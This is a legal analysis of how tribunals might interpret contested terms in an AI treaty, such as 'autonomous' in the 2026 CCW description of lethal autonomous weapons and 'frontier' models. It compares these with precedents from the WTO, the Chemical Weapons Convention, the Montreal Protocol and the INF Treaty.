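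A later WTO panel applied similar reasoning to a declaration on patents and public health that ministers had adopted at the same Doha meeting. According to KEI, a group that campaigns on access to medicines, the panel found that the declaration expressed members' agreement on how to approach interpreting the WTO's intellectual property treaty. If the parties to an AI treaty defined "frontier" or "safety" by consensus in similarly direct language, a tribunal would probably follow their definition under Article 31(3)(a) and *Clove Cigarettes*. A recorded objection to the substance, or wording that only encouraged governments to use the definition, would make this less likely.

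### "International standard"

In *US–Tuna II*, Mexico challenged the American rules on labelling tuna "dolphin-safe". The agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. Mexico argued that the definition of "dolphin-safe" under a regional dolphin conservation agreement, to which both countries belonged, was such a standard. The Appellate Body therefore had to decide who can set an international standard.

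The treaty requires an international body to be open to at least all WTO members, but does not explain what "open" means in practice. To interpret the word, the Appellate Body used a 2000 decision by the WTO committee on technical barriers to trade, which listed principles for developing international standards, including transparency, openness and consensus. It treated the decision as a subsequent agreement and concluded from it that a body must be open without discrimination at every stage of its work. Countries could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, which required a consensus of the existing parties. Mexico argued that the invitation was a formality but failed to prove it. The dolphin agreement's definition was therefore not an international standard.

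*Tuna* (2012), a commentary published shortly after the Appellate Body's ruling, points out that a body can qualify as a standardising body even if it has issued only one standard and mainly does other things. The harder requirement is that it must also satisfy the committee's principles.

The committee's decision was weaker evidence of agreement on meaning than the Doha text, because the committee was giving guidance to standards bodies and did not claim to define a treaty term. If a government joins a consensus on such guidance, a tribunal may later use it to interpret a binding rule. If a small group of governments wrote an AI testing standard and admitted new members only by invitation, the standard would probably fail the *Tuna II* test in a WTO dispute. The result could differ if invitations were automatic.

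### A majority vote on "law enforcement"

The members had reached consensus in both WTO cases, but the parties to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention voted on the meaning of "law enforcement" in 2021 without consensus.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and its type and quantity must also be consistent with such a purpose. The Convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and open to inspection, but they do not limit the ban. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, no schedule covered that family of chemicals, but the agent was still a chemical weapon because of its purpose. In 2019 the parties added Novichok agents to the schedules through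 a simplified procedure for technical changes. The definition can therefore cover a new poison before the parties add it to the schedules.

The weak point of a purpose-based definition is the list of permitted purposes. The Convention's list includes "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but the Convention does not define law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol related to the painkiller fentanyl. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the chemical. Other governments began to worry that states could develop such weapons and describe them as law enforcement equipment.

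On 1 December 2021 the conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), under which the aerosolised use of such chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The OPCW's smaller Executive Council had adopted the same understanding in March. The United States, Australia, Switzerland and 49 other countries sponsored the conference decision, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Switzerland (2022), in a statement published after the meeting, regretted the lack of consensus but considered a roll-call vote justified after many years of discussion.

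Russia voted against the decision. Its representative, Alexander Shulgin, argued that it ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it banned. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted him as saying that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields.

The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the decision concerns only aerosols used for law enforcement and so does not affect farmers or hospitals. The Convention has also never depended on a complete list of chemicals. Shulgin had a better point about certainty, since police need to know which substances count as acting on the central nervous system.

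The decision's legal force is uncertain. It met the conference's voting rule, which requires two-thirds of those voting yes or no when consensus fails. But fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 member states voted for it, and ten voted against (OPCW 2021). Because it does not show agreement between all the parties, it cannot be a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3)(a). It also could not have passed as an amendment, because the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow one if any party votes against it.

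Supporters can argue that the conference has power to take decisions on any matter within the Convention's scope, and that an organisation's practice helps to interpret its founding treaty. Opponents can reply that this power does not extend to binding a minority to a disputed meaning. A tribunal would probably treat the decision as supplementary evidence under Article 32, much as the International Court of Justice gave limited weight to contested resolutions in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. In practice, the decision mainly affects the 85 governments that voted for it, because any of them would now struggle to defend using such an aerosol. If an AI treaty's conference voted on the meaning of "autonomous" over the objections of major military powers, the result would probably be similar.

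### Agreeing in advance to be outvoted

The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, accepted majority decisions in advance. They can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers through an "adjustment". They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notification, and no parliament has to ratify it.

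The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 turned this into a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 moved the deadline up to 1996.

The power to adjust does not extend to new chemicals. To control hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, the parties had to adopt an amendment in 2016, and it binds only the governments that ratify it. Successive amendments also made it unclear whether the treaty's restrictions on trade with any "State not party to this Protocol" applied to a country that had ratified the treaty but not its later amendments. In 2003 the parties decided that, for one group of chemicals, a state generally had to accept both relevant amendments to count as a party. They exempted developing countries until 2016 and gave other states extra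 time if they promised to ratify. The International Law Commission also cites this decision as an example of a subsequent agreement.

The Montreal procedure is the best available model for a compute threshold. A treaty could state a number and let a qualified majority change it, so the parties would not have to present the change as an interpretation. The leading AI powers might refuse, however. Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol concerned known chemicals for which companies were developing substitutes, whereas a majority that controlled a compute threshold could restrict a technology that a few governments regard as vital to their security. Those governments would probably demand a veto, or a rule that the number could change only within set limits.

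### Ocean fertilisation: interpret first, amend later

The parties to the treaties on dumping waste at sea, the 1972 London Convention and its 1996 Protocol, had no such procedure for a new activity. In the 2000s, companies proposed adding iron to the ocean to make plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. The treaties define dumping as deliberately disposing of matter at sea, but exclude placing matter there for another purpose if this is not contrary to the treaties' aims. The companies could therefore argue that adding iron was not dumping, because its purpose was not disposal.

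In 2008 the parties adopted a resolution agreeing that the treaties covered ocean fertilisation. They agreed that legitimate scientific research could count as placement for a purpose other than disposal, and that, given what scientists then knew, governments should not allow any other ocean fertilisation. In 2010 they adopted a framework for assessing research proposals, which gave governments a procedure for applying the term "legitimate scientific research" without a complete definition of science.

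The resolution was not binding in itself. In 2011 the parties considered a further interpretative resolution and asked the legal office of the International Maritime Organization, which hosts the treaties' secretariat, for advice. The office replied that a resolution could be a subsequent agreement, but that even a consensus decision would not bind all the parties. The International Law Commission accepted the office's conclusion but found that the office had wrongly assumed that a subsequent agreement could bind only as a treaty or an amendment.

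The weakness became apparent in 2012, when a company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada. The following year the Protocol's parties adopted an amendment that would set binding rules for ocean fertilisation and let them add other kinds of marine geoengineering. Two-thirds of the parties must accept the amendment before it takes effect, and more than ten years later only a handful had done so. The parties have therefore had to rely mostly on the non-binding resolutions.

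An earlier interpretation of the London Convention was followed by a binding rule. In 1990 the parties resolved that the Convention was the appropriate body to deal with burying low-level radioactive waste under the seabed from ships. In 1993 they adopted a binding ban on dumping radioactive waste, using a procedure that let changes to an annex take effect by tacit acceptance. The International Law Commission considers that this amendment confirmed the 1990 interpretation. The comparison suggests that an agreed interpretation can lead to a binding rule, but only if the amendment procedure is easy enough to use.

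### Was an armed drone a cruise missile?

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty defined its terms far more precisely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air through aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The ban applied to ground-launched cruise missiles that delivered weapons.

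Because the dispute over lasers and the ABM Treaty was still going on, the two governments exchanged notes in May 1988 confirming that the INF Treaty covered missiles carrying weapons based on future technologies. The notes did not address unmanned aircraft that could fire weapons and return to base. When the United States later deployed Predator and Reaper drones, Russia complained that they met every part of the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States answered that the drones were reusable aircraft that took off and landed, whereas a missile makes a one-way trip.

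Russia had a reasonable argument from the text, because the definition did not require the vehicle to destroy itself. The United States had a stronger argument from context, because the treaty also defined launchers for cruise missiles, and a Reaper uses a runway. A tribunal applying Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention would probably have favoured the United States, but not with much certainty. The American argument would have been much weaker for a long-range, one-way attack drone that explodes on its target, like those Russia and Ukraine have since used in large numbers. The negotiators had defined a cruise missile by how it flew, and later drones flew the same way but did a different job.

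The treaty ended over a different dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range, and in 2017 it publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia put the missile's maximum range at 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's 500-kilometre limit. Both governments accepted that limit, and the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it could fly in its standard design mode until it ran out of fuel.

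The disagreement was therefore about facts. The United States alleged that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher for missiles that were not meant for use on land, so by this account Russia had combined two kinds of test to conceal a prohibited weapon. Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and its joint commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the matter. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher to foreign military attachés, but the United States refused to attend because a static display could not prove the missile's range. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

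A compute threshold could fail in the same way. Two governments might agree on the number and on how to count operations, yet disagree about how much computation a secret training run had used. No rule of interpretation can resolve that factual dispute, so the threshold would work only as well as the inspections or technical monitoring used to check it.

### Changing a political commitment alone

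The Missile Technology Control Regime is a political commitment, not a treaty. Its 35 members co-ordinate export controls on missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The strictest controls apply to systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The guidelines set a "strong presumption of denial" for these systems, so members are supposed to refuse nearly all requests to export them. The regime's technical list groups cruise missiles with drones as unmanned aerial vehicles, so drones that meet both thresholds also face the strictest controls.

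The United States wanted to sell such drones, and China, which is not a member, was already selling armed drones to some of the same buyers. American officials proposed relaxing the controls on slower drones, but the members, which make changes by consensus, did not agree. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would apply the change anyway, using a speed limit that was not in the regime's list. It would treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less restricted category, in which governments can decide on exports case by case.

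In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and announced that it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews those of fighter aircraft. This brought US export policy closer to the earlier US argument under the INF Treaty that a reusable armed drone is an aircraft and not a missile, but moved it further from the regime's list, which expressly includes drones.

If the regime had been a treaty, the American announcements would have been one party's practice under Article 32, and the other members could have alleged a breach. But the guidelines were not legally binding, and they left each export decision to the government concerned. The other members could object or adopt the American reading themselves.

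Governments that limit AI exports or training through a political commitment should expect the same problem. The most powerful members can reinterpret a category as soon as it reduces their sales or military advantage, even if a precise number defines it. Requiring members to consult each other before changing their reading would give the others more influence, but each government would still make the final decision.

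## How would "autonomous" be read?

No treaty in force defines an autonomous weapon, but governments have agreed on a description of one. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017 they have met as a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which adopts its reports by consensus. The GGE's report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes a LAWS by what it can do rather than what its makers built it for.

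The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties (2025) restated the GGE's mandate, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, therefore called the description of lethal autonomous weapons a "working characterization", and the Czech delegate stressed that it was not a legal definition. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) nevertheless described the text as "defining" such weapons.

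### From the 2024 draft to paragraph 25

The chair worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised during the talks. In the November 2024 version, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025), a LAWS was an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that enabled the system to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. In the December 2025 version, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the combination was "functionally integrated", and the system had to be one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no "human operator" intervening.

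In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the adopted opening of paragraph 25. It now defines a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of doing so both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

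The change from "and/or" to a plain list narrowed the text. The 2024 wording covered a weapon that either identified or selected its targets before engaging them, while the adopted wording requires that it be able to do both. If soldiers identify ten enemy vehicles and the weapon chooses which to hit, the 2024 wording covers the weapon, but the adopted wording arguably does not.

The wording about the operator also changed. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) notes that American military policy defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. A later draft replaced "a human operator" with "a human operating the system", and the United States then asked for "human being". The adopted phrase describes an activity rather than a job. A commander who approves a mission from headquarters is not operating the weapon, so that approval alone would probably not take the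 weapon outside the characterisation. The earlier drafts had also specified that the operator did not intervene "in the execution of these tasks". Without those words, the opening sentence does not specify at what stage an intervention must come.

The fullest public account of the final week comes from transcripts that the UN produces by speech recognition and labels unofficial. The UN disarmament office's official document list (UNODA, 2026) confirms the sequence of drafts, and the words Sari quotes fit the transcripts. But the transcripts contain errors that would matter in a legal dispute. In the transcript for the afternoon of 31 August, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), Nigeria appears to object to the phrase "with little force" when the phrase under discussion was "with lethal force". The same transcript seems to drop the word "not" from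 a Mexican proposal, which turns an exclusion into an inclusion. A government that wanted to rely on a delegate's exact words would need the recording or a written statement.

### "Lethal"

The GGE's mandate covers lethal systems, but delegations disagreed about how to express lethality. Panama argued that the word had no basis in international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), which protects civilians from injury as well as death. As a compromise, under subparagraph (b) of the draft, a weapon could be a LAWS even if a particular use of it killed nobody.

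South Korea wanted the opening sentence to mention lethal force as well, and Australia supported this. On 31 August the chair added "with lethal force", and told Panama bluntly that he needed the words to get consensus. Panama asked whether a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb would now fall outside the text. Austria and Nigeria thought the addition contradicted subparagraph (b). Russia, which wanted some reference to lethality, objected that international law does not define "lethal force" and suggested "lethal consequences".

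The adopted phrase refers to a consequence, as Russia had suggested. Read on its own, though, "in a way that results in loss of life" could mean that a weapon qualifies only if someone dies. The chair addressed this point before the GGE adopted the report.

### Capability or purpose?

India proposed replacing "can" with "designed to". China wanted to limit the characterisation to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate cited a device that marks targets or lights up a battlefield. Such a device could hit and kill someone in extreme circumstances, but China did not think it should therefore fall under rules meant for highly lethal weapons.

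The chair replied that armies often use weapons in ways their designers did not intend. His example was the German 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be very effective against tanks. Ireland and Mexico also opposed wording based on design, because they thought it would exclude too many systems.

The chair's revision that day had accidentally reopened the question. He had replaced "functionally integrated" with a simpler requirement that the components "operate together to" identify, select and engage a target, and the word "can" had been lost. Ireland pointed out that "to" might imply design and intent. Britain and Russia also asked him to restore "can", for their own reasons. The adopted wording, "is capable of", therefore had support from governments that disagreed about whether LAWS need new rules at all, and a tribunal could not easily dismiss it as one side's preference.

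China's concern about breadth was reasonable, because the words "is capable of" do not indicate how likely a lethal result must be. But its own test would be hard to apply, because the government that builds a weapon controls most of the evidence about what its designers intended, and a weapon can have several purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its weapons mainly by purpose, but the purpose that matters is what the holder intends to do with a chemical, and inspectors can compare the types and quantities with the stated use. Software that recognises a truck for surveillance may also be able to guide an attack on one, and inspectors cannot infer its intended use from its quantity.

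### The understandings the chair put on record

Hours before the GGE adopted its report, the chair used a formal session to record "the understandings on which the Group has proceeded". According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement. A system that can kill therefore qualifies even if nobody dies on a given occasion. He added that the characterisation does not depend on a system's design purpose or primary function. The GGE had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

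He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in subparagraph (a). Under the first sentence, a system still meets the characterisation if a human has set out the potential targets, or their characteristics, in advance. The second sentence excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the target or the specific group of targets.

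Several delegations had worried that a "specific group" might be a broad category, such as all enemy tanks in a valley. Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine each member. The chair kept his wording because "group" would otherwise be redundant, but he largely met their concern by explaining that a specific group is one the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation. If the personnel choose only a category and the system decides which objects within it to attack, the system still falls within the characterisation.

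The chair then asked whether any delegation wanted to speak, and none objected to the understandings.

### Consensus without agreement?

Türkiye's delegate spoke about the legal effect of the report, and said at the outset that she would not discuss the wording of paragraph 25. Türkiye regarded the characterisation as descriptive and as leaving future understandings open, citing subparagraph (c). In its view, the elements created no new obligations, and where they used "must", they only reflected duties that each state already had. Türkiye also opposed treating the GGE's work as a basis for a binding treaty. It asked for the statement to appear in the record, and the chair agreed.

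Türkiye's view of the report's legal status was not unusual. France and Portugal had also pointed out that the delegates were not negotiating a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. The chair had removed one paragraph because some governments thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. None of this contradicts the capability reading, since a government can accept a description of a weapon without accepting any duty concerning it.

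Sari goes further and doubts that governments agreed on what they were describing. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon could not work without it. On that reading, a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery would fall outside the system, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that "operating together" meant the same as "functionally integrated". Sari doubts this, because components can work together much more loosely.

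His main example is a network in which one sensor finds a possible target, a computer elsewhere checks it, and whichever launcher is best placed attacks it. The combination may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can determine in advance which parts make up the LAWS. A literal reading of "capable" might include any asset that could contribute to an attack. States party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires legal reviews of new weapons, might then have to review equipment that is not itself a weapon.

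The negotiating record partly answers this criticism. Australia had said that the text was not meant to cover systems that merely give information to a LAWS. Britain preferred "operate together" because "functionally integrated" had no settled meaning, not because it wanted a wider text. An interpreter who found the adopted words ambiguous could use these statements and the chair's explanation to exclude the weather station. They help much less with the changing network, where the sensor may be performing one of the three functions named in the text. Governments agreed that capability matters, but they did not settle how to draw the boundary of the system that must have it.

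### The 2026 Review Conference

At a September preparatory meeting, the chair said the GGE had asked the CCW's Seventh Review Conference to endorse the group's elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

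In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to lead the conference's work on the subject, proposed negotiations on a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year for the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, notes that a group of seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier.

The conference ended on 21 November without adopting a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the governments that opposed such a mandate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the CCW's consensus rule let the opponents block it. The GGE instead received a two-year mandate to draw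 up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after they have drafted it.

The word "instrument" is another case of constructive ambiguity. The parties had a proposal for a protocol and chose a neutral word instead, so a government could not later argue that the mandate itself showed an intention to create legal obligations.

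### What the 2026 record would be worth

The CCW's existing text does not regulate "autonomous" weapons by name, so the 2026 report is not a subsequent agreement on the meaning of that term in the treaty. The report's value under the Vienna Convention depends on how states use it in a later protocol.

If a protocol copied paragraph 25 into a definitions clause, the words would become part of the treaty and supply the special meaning, so nobody would have to prove one under Article 31(4). The 2026 report and the statements behind it would then be preparatory work under Article 32. A report by the same group on the same subject should easily meet Le Bouthillier's condition that an expert draft clearly influenced the final text.

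The record would carry more weight if the parties adopted the chair's understandings together with the protocol. Article 31(2)(a) would then make them part of the context, and an interpreter would have to consider them even if the text seemed clear. Disarmament negotiators did something similar for the 1977 convention on environmental modification, which prohibits techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects but does not define those words. They recorded agreed understandings in the report that accompanied the draft, including one that put "widespread" at several hundred square kilometres.

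A protocol that used "autonomous" without defining it would leave the most room for dispute. Many weapons that meet the 2026 characterisation would be only "automated" under the *ISO/IEC 22989* standard, which defines "autonomous" more narrowly. A tribunal would probably find the word ambiguous and use the 2026 report to choose the broader sense, much as the WTO Appellate Body used a shared classification in *US–Gambling* to decide what "sporting" meant. The report would be better evidence than the standard because governments wrote it specifically for weapons.

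The chair's understandings have less authority than the report, because the delegations adopted the report but only heard the understandings. UNODA's list of documents contains no separate paper of them. Still, a chair's uncontested explanation is one of the better kinds of preparatory work. The understandings also avoid the problem in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, where the Court could not tell what the negotiators had meant by dropping a phrase. Here the chair stated that the GGE had considered tests based on purpose and had not adopted them, and China then joined the consensus. China could reply that it had accepted only a working text that the parties might change. That would be a good argument for reopening the question in 2027, but it would be weak if the final protocol kept the same words.

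States that join later might object to the use of a negotiation they took no part in. In the *River Oder* case of 1929, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to consider the preparatory work of the Treaty of Versailles because three of the states before it had not attended the conference. In 1966, the International Law Commission declined to make this a general rule, reasoning that a state can ask to see the record before it joins. The UN broadcasts the formal sessions of the GGE and publishes recordings, so they are easy to consult. Nigeria took part in the discussion of paragraph 25 as an observer, so it could hardly claim to be surprised by it if it joined a protocol later.

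The chair held several rounds of informal consultations in June and August, and moved the most difficult paragraphs on human control to an informal evening meeting. A bargain from those meetings that never reached the formal record should carry little weight against a government that did not attend. The parties to a protocol could avoid much of this argument by attaching their understandings to it.

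### An air-defence gun under both readings

Many warships carry a gun with an automatic mode for defence against missiles. In a simple version, radar detects an approaching object, software compares its speed and course with stored criteria, and the gun fires unless an operator stops it. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) points out that existing systems of this type have simple target profiles and stay close to their users. The users are therefore more likely to understand what will trigger the weapon, and can switch it off. The Czech delegate did not want the characterisation to cover such defences automatically.

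Under the capability reading, the gun is autonomous even if an operator watches throughout and can stop it, because it can identify, select and engage an object without anyone intervening. The stored criteria do not change this, because they describe a category of targets and the gun determines which objects belong to that category.

The requirement of lethality is harder to apply. If the automatic mode can fire at crewed aircraft, the gun is plainly capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. If the software reliably rejects everything except uncrewed missiles, the government that owns the gun can argue that the gun lacks this capability in automatic mode. An opponent could answer that stray rounds or falling debris might kill people. A tribunal would probably treat that risk as too remote, since otherwise nearly every weapon would satisfy the requirement and the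 word "lethal" would be redundant. But the capability reading alone does not resolve this question, and the chair's understandings do not address it.

The result also depends on how the crew uses the gun. If an officer orders it to engage a particular incoming aircraft, subparagraph (a) excludes the system, because a person has determined the target. The opening of paragraph 25 concerns what the gun can do, while this exclusion depends on what its crew did. The most workable way to reconcile them is to ask what the gun can do in the mode the crew is using. The gun would then be a LAWS in automatic mode but not when a person chooses each target.

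Under China's proposed wording, the gun would not be a LAWS in any mode, because its makers designed it primarily to protect a ship, not to kill people. But the same reasoning would exclude far more dangerous weapons. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives onto it. If its makers built it to destroy radars, they can say that its primary purpose is to destroy equipment, even though the radar's crew will often die. Much the same is true of weapons for use against tanks, ships and aircraft. The purpose reading would keep ordinary air defences out of the characterisation, but it would leave little in it except anti-personnel weapons.

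Governments that want to protect air defences could do so more precisely by expressly exempting weapons that fire only at uncrewed objects, or by imposing lighter duties on them. The dispute over armed drones under the INF Treaty shows the risk of leaving such a boundary undefined.

### "Control and human judgment"

The 2026 report also requires "control and human judgment" over these weapons. An earlier paper by the chair, in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross urged governments in ICRC (2026) not to narrow paragraph 25, and it continues to call for "meaningful human control". The GGE's phrase includes neither "context-appropriate" nor "meaningful", and "human" comes only before "judgment". A government could therefore argue that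 software may exercise the control. The grammar allows this reading, but the argument is unlikely to succeed because the surrounding provisions concern the responsibilities of people.

The more realistic dispute is over how much a person must do. A strict reading requires that someone be able to assess and stop each attack, while a loose reading requires only that someone approved the mission and set its limits. Türkiye put the loose reading on record. It understood the text not to require constant direct control at every phase, and not to rule out autonomous functions within limits a human had already authorised. It also denied that the phrase creates any standard beyond existing humanitarian law. Russia similarly wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

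The ordinary meaning of "control" covers both readings, so a tribunal would turn to the context. The chair said the requirement was meant to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Another draft provision listed factors such as the area, the duration and scale of the operation, and the types of targets. Together these suggest a test that varies with the situation. An officer who switches the ship's gun to automatic mode on the open sea, with no civilian aircraft nearby, may exercise enough control by watching the screen, but watching the screen may not be enough near a busy airport.

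If a protocol required control "to ensure" compliance, a tribunal would probably ask whether the arrangement was reasonable for that purpose rather than define "control". The International Court of Justice took this approach to "for purposes of scientific research" in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. This prediction rests on Article 31(1) and that judgment. It would change if the protocol specified a minimum, such as a person's approval of every target. A clause leaving the form of control entirely to each state would weaken the requirement, although a tribunal could still ask whether the state had exercised any control.

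The November 2026 statement on military AI by Presidents Trump and Xi is a looser comparison. A leaders' statement is normally a political commitment, and two governments cannot settle the meaning of a text for the CCW's 128 parties. Still, either government could be embarrassed if it later gave a narrower meaning to words it had used there. Such wording may also not transfer well from one weapon to another. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Control over that single decision means that a person makes it. Applied to a ship's gun, the same meaning would rule out the automatic mode altogether, which few naval powers would accept.

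### How a tribunal would probably read "autonomous"

If a binding protocol kept the words of paragraph 25, a tribunal would very probably apply the capability reading. A weapon would be autonomous if it could identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its makers had intended. This reading rests mainly on the text, under Article 31(1) of the Vienna Convention, and the chair's understandings would confirm it under Article 32. It also fits *Chicken Cuts*, in which the Appellate Body interpreted "salted" by what the salt had done to the meat rather than by whether the salt was meant to preserve it.

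A tribunal would probably reach the same outcome if a protocol left "autonomous" undefined, but this is less certain. The tribunal would then depend on the 2026 report as preparatory work, as in *US–Gambling*, and one side could cite technical standards that use the word more narrowly.

New wording from the talks in 2027 and 2028 could change either prediction. A reference to design or primary function would revive the purpose reading, and the 2026 record would then support it by showing that the parties had deliberately changed their position. An exception for defensive systems would exclude many air-defence guns from the protocol, but the capability test would still apply to everything else. After the protocol entered into force, the parties could also establish a narrower reading through a subsequent agreement or consistent practice, but the major military powers could not do this if the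 other parties objected.

Predictions about networks of sensors and launchers are much less certain. Neither the text nor the chair's understandings determine where one weapon system ends and another begins, and no precedent deals with a weapon whose parts change from one attack to the next.

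## How would "frontier" be read?

The experts' 2026 description of autonomous weapons concerns what a weapon can do, so a weapon that meets it today will still meet it in ten years. "Frontier" compares one AI model with others, so the models it refers to change whenever a developer produces a stronger one. They also change faster than they used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on a combined index of AI tests have risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024. A treaty that restricts "frontier models" without further explanation leaves open when models are compared and how close to the best a model must be.

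### How laws and pledges use the word

In November 2023, governments including the United States and China met at Bletchley Park in Britain and agreed on a declaration that applied "frontier" mainly to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies used almost the same wording in a set of safety commitments, but left out "today's".

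The word "today's" could decide a case. In a document dated 1 November 2023, it most naturally refers to the models of that day, so any later model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 would always count as "frontier". The Seoul formula omits the word, so its threshold can rise as the leading models improve. An interpreter should be careful about relying on this omission, since *Qatar v. Bahrain* showed that dropping a phrase may prove little. Both texts are also political commitments, and the companies' conduct does not count as subsequent practice.

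The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not use the term "frontier". It regulates "general-purpose AI models" and places heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. The developer can contest the classification, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold to reflect better algorithms. The threshold is therefore evidence that a model meets a relative standard.

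California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 includes a compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed under European law to be among the most advanced models, but it would not be a frontier model in California.

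Researchers have begun to use California's threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which countries host a frontier developer. The paper counts France and Canada as having none, because the estimated computation used for Mistral AI's and Cohere's models falls below the threshold.

The newest American text again uses "frontier" without defining it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for companies that train and deploy "frontier models". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight, from internal monitoring to a board committee, but mentions no threshold for which models need them.

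### What weight would a national definition carry?

A tribunal could treat national laws as evidence of what a word ordinarily means, although a national definition cannot excuse a breach of a treaty. In *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1998), the International Court of Justice interpreted "conservation and management measures" in a Canadian declaration that limited the Court's jurisdiction. It looked at treaties and several countries' fisheries laws, found that they used the phrase in the same broad sense, and adopted that sense.

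There is no such agreement among AI laws. The European and Californian thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and most governments have none. Schwab and colleagues examined binding instruments in 20 jurisdictions and found that three-quarters did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions they found were mostly in guidance and strategy documents. A tribunal could find a common core meaning in this material (general-purpose models near the top of the range), but not a threshold.

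A national definition is more useful against the government that wrote it. In *Chicken Cuts*, the EC's earlier customs rules counted against its reading of "salted". If the EU joined an AI treaty and later argued that "frontier" covered only the two or three best models in the world, other parties could point to the much wider category in its own Act. California's law would be weaker evidence against the United States, because federal negotiators could say they had never adopted it. A law implementing the treaty could count for more, as subsequent practice, if the other parties accepted its reading.

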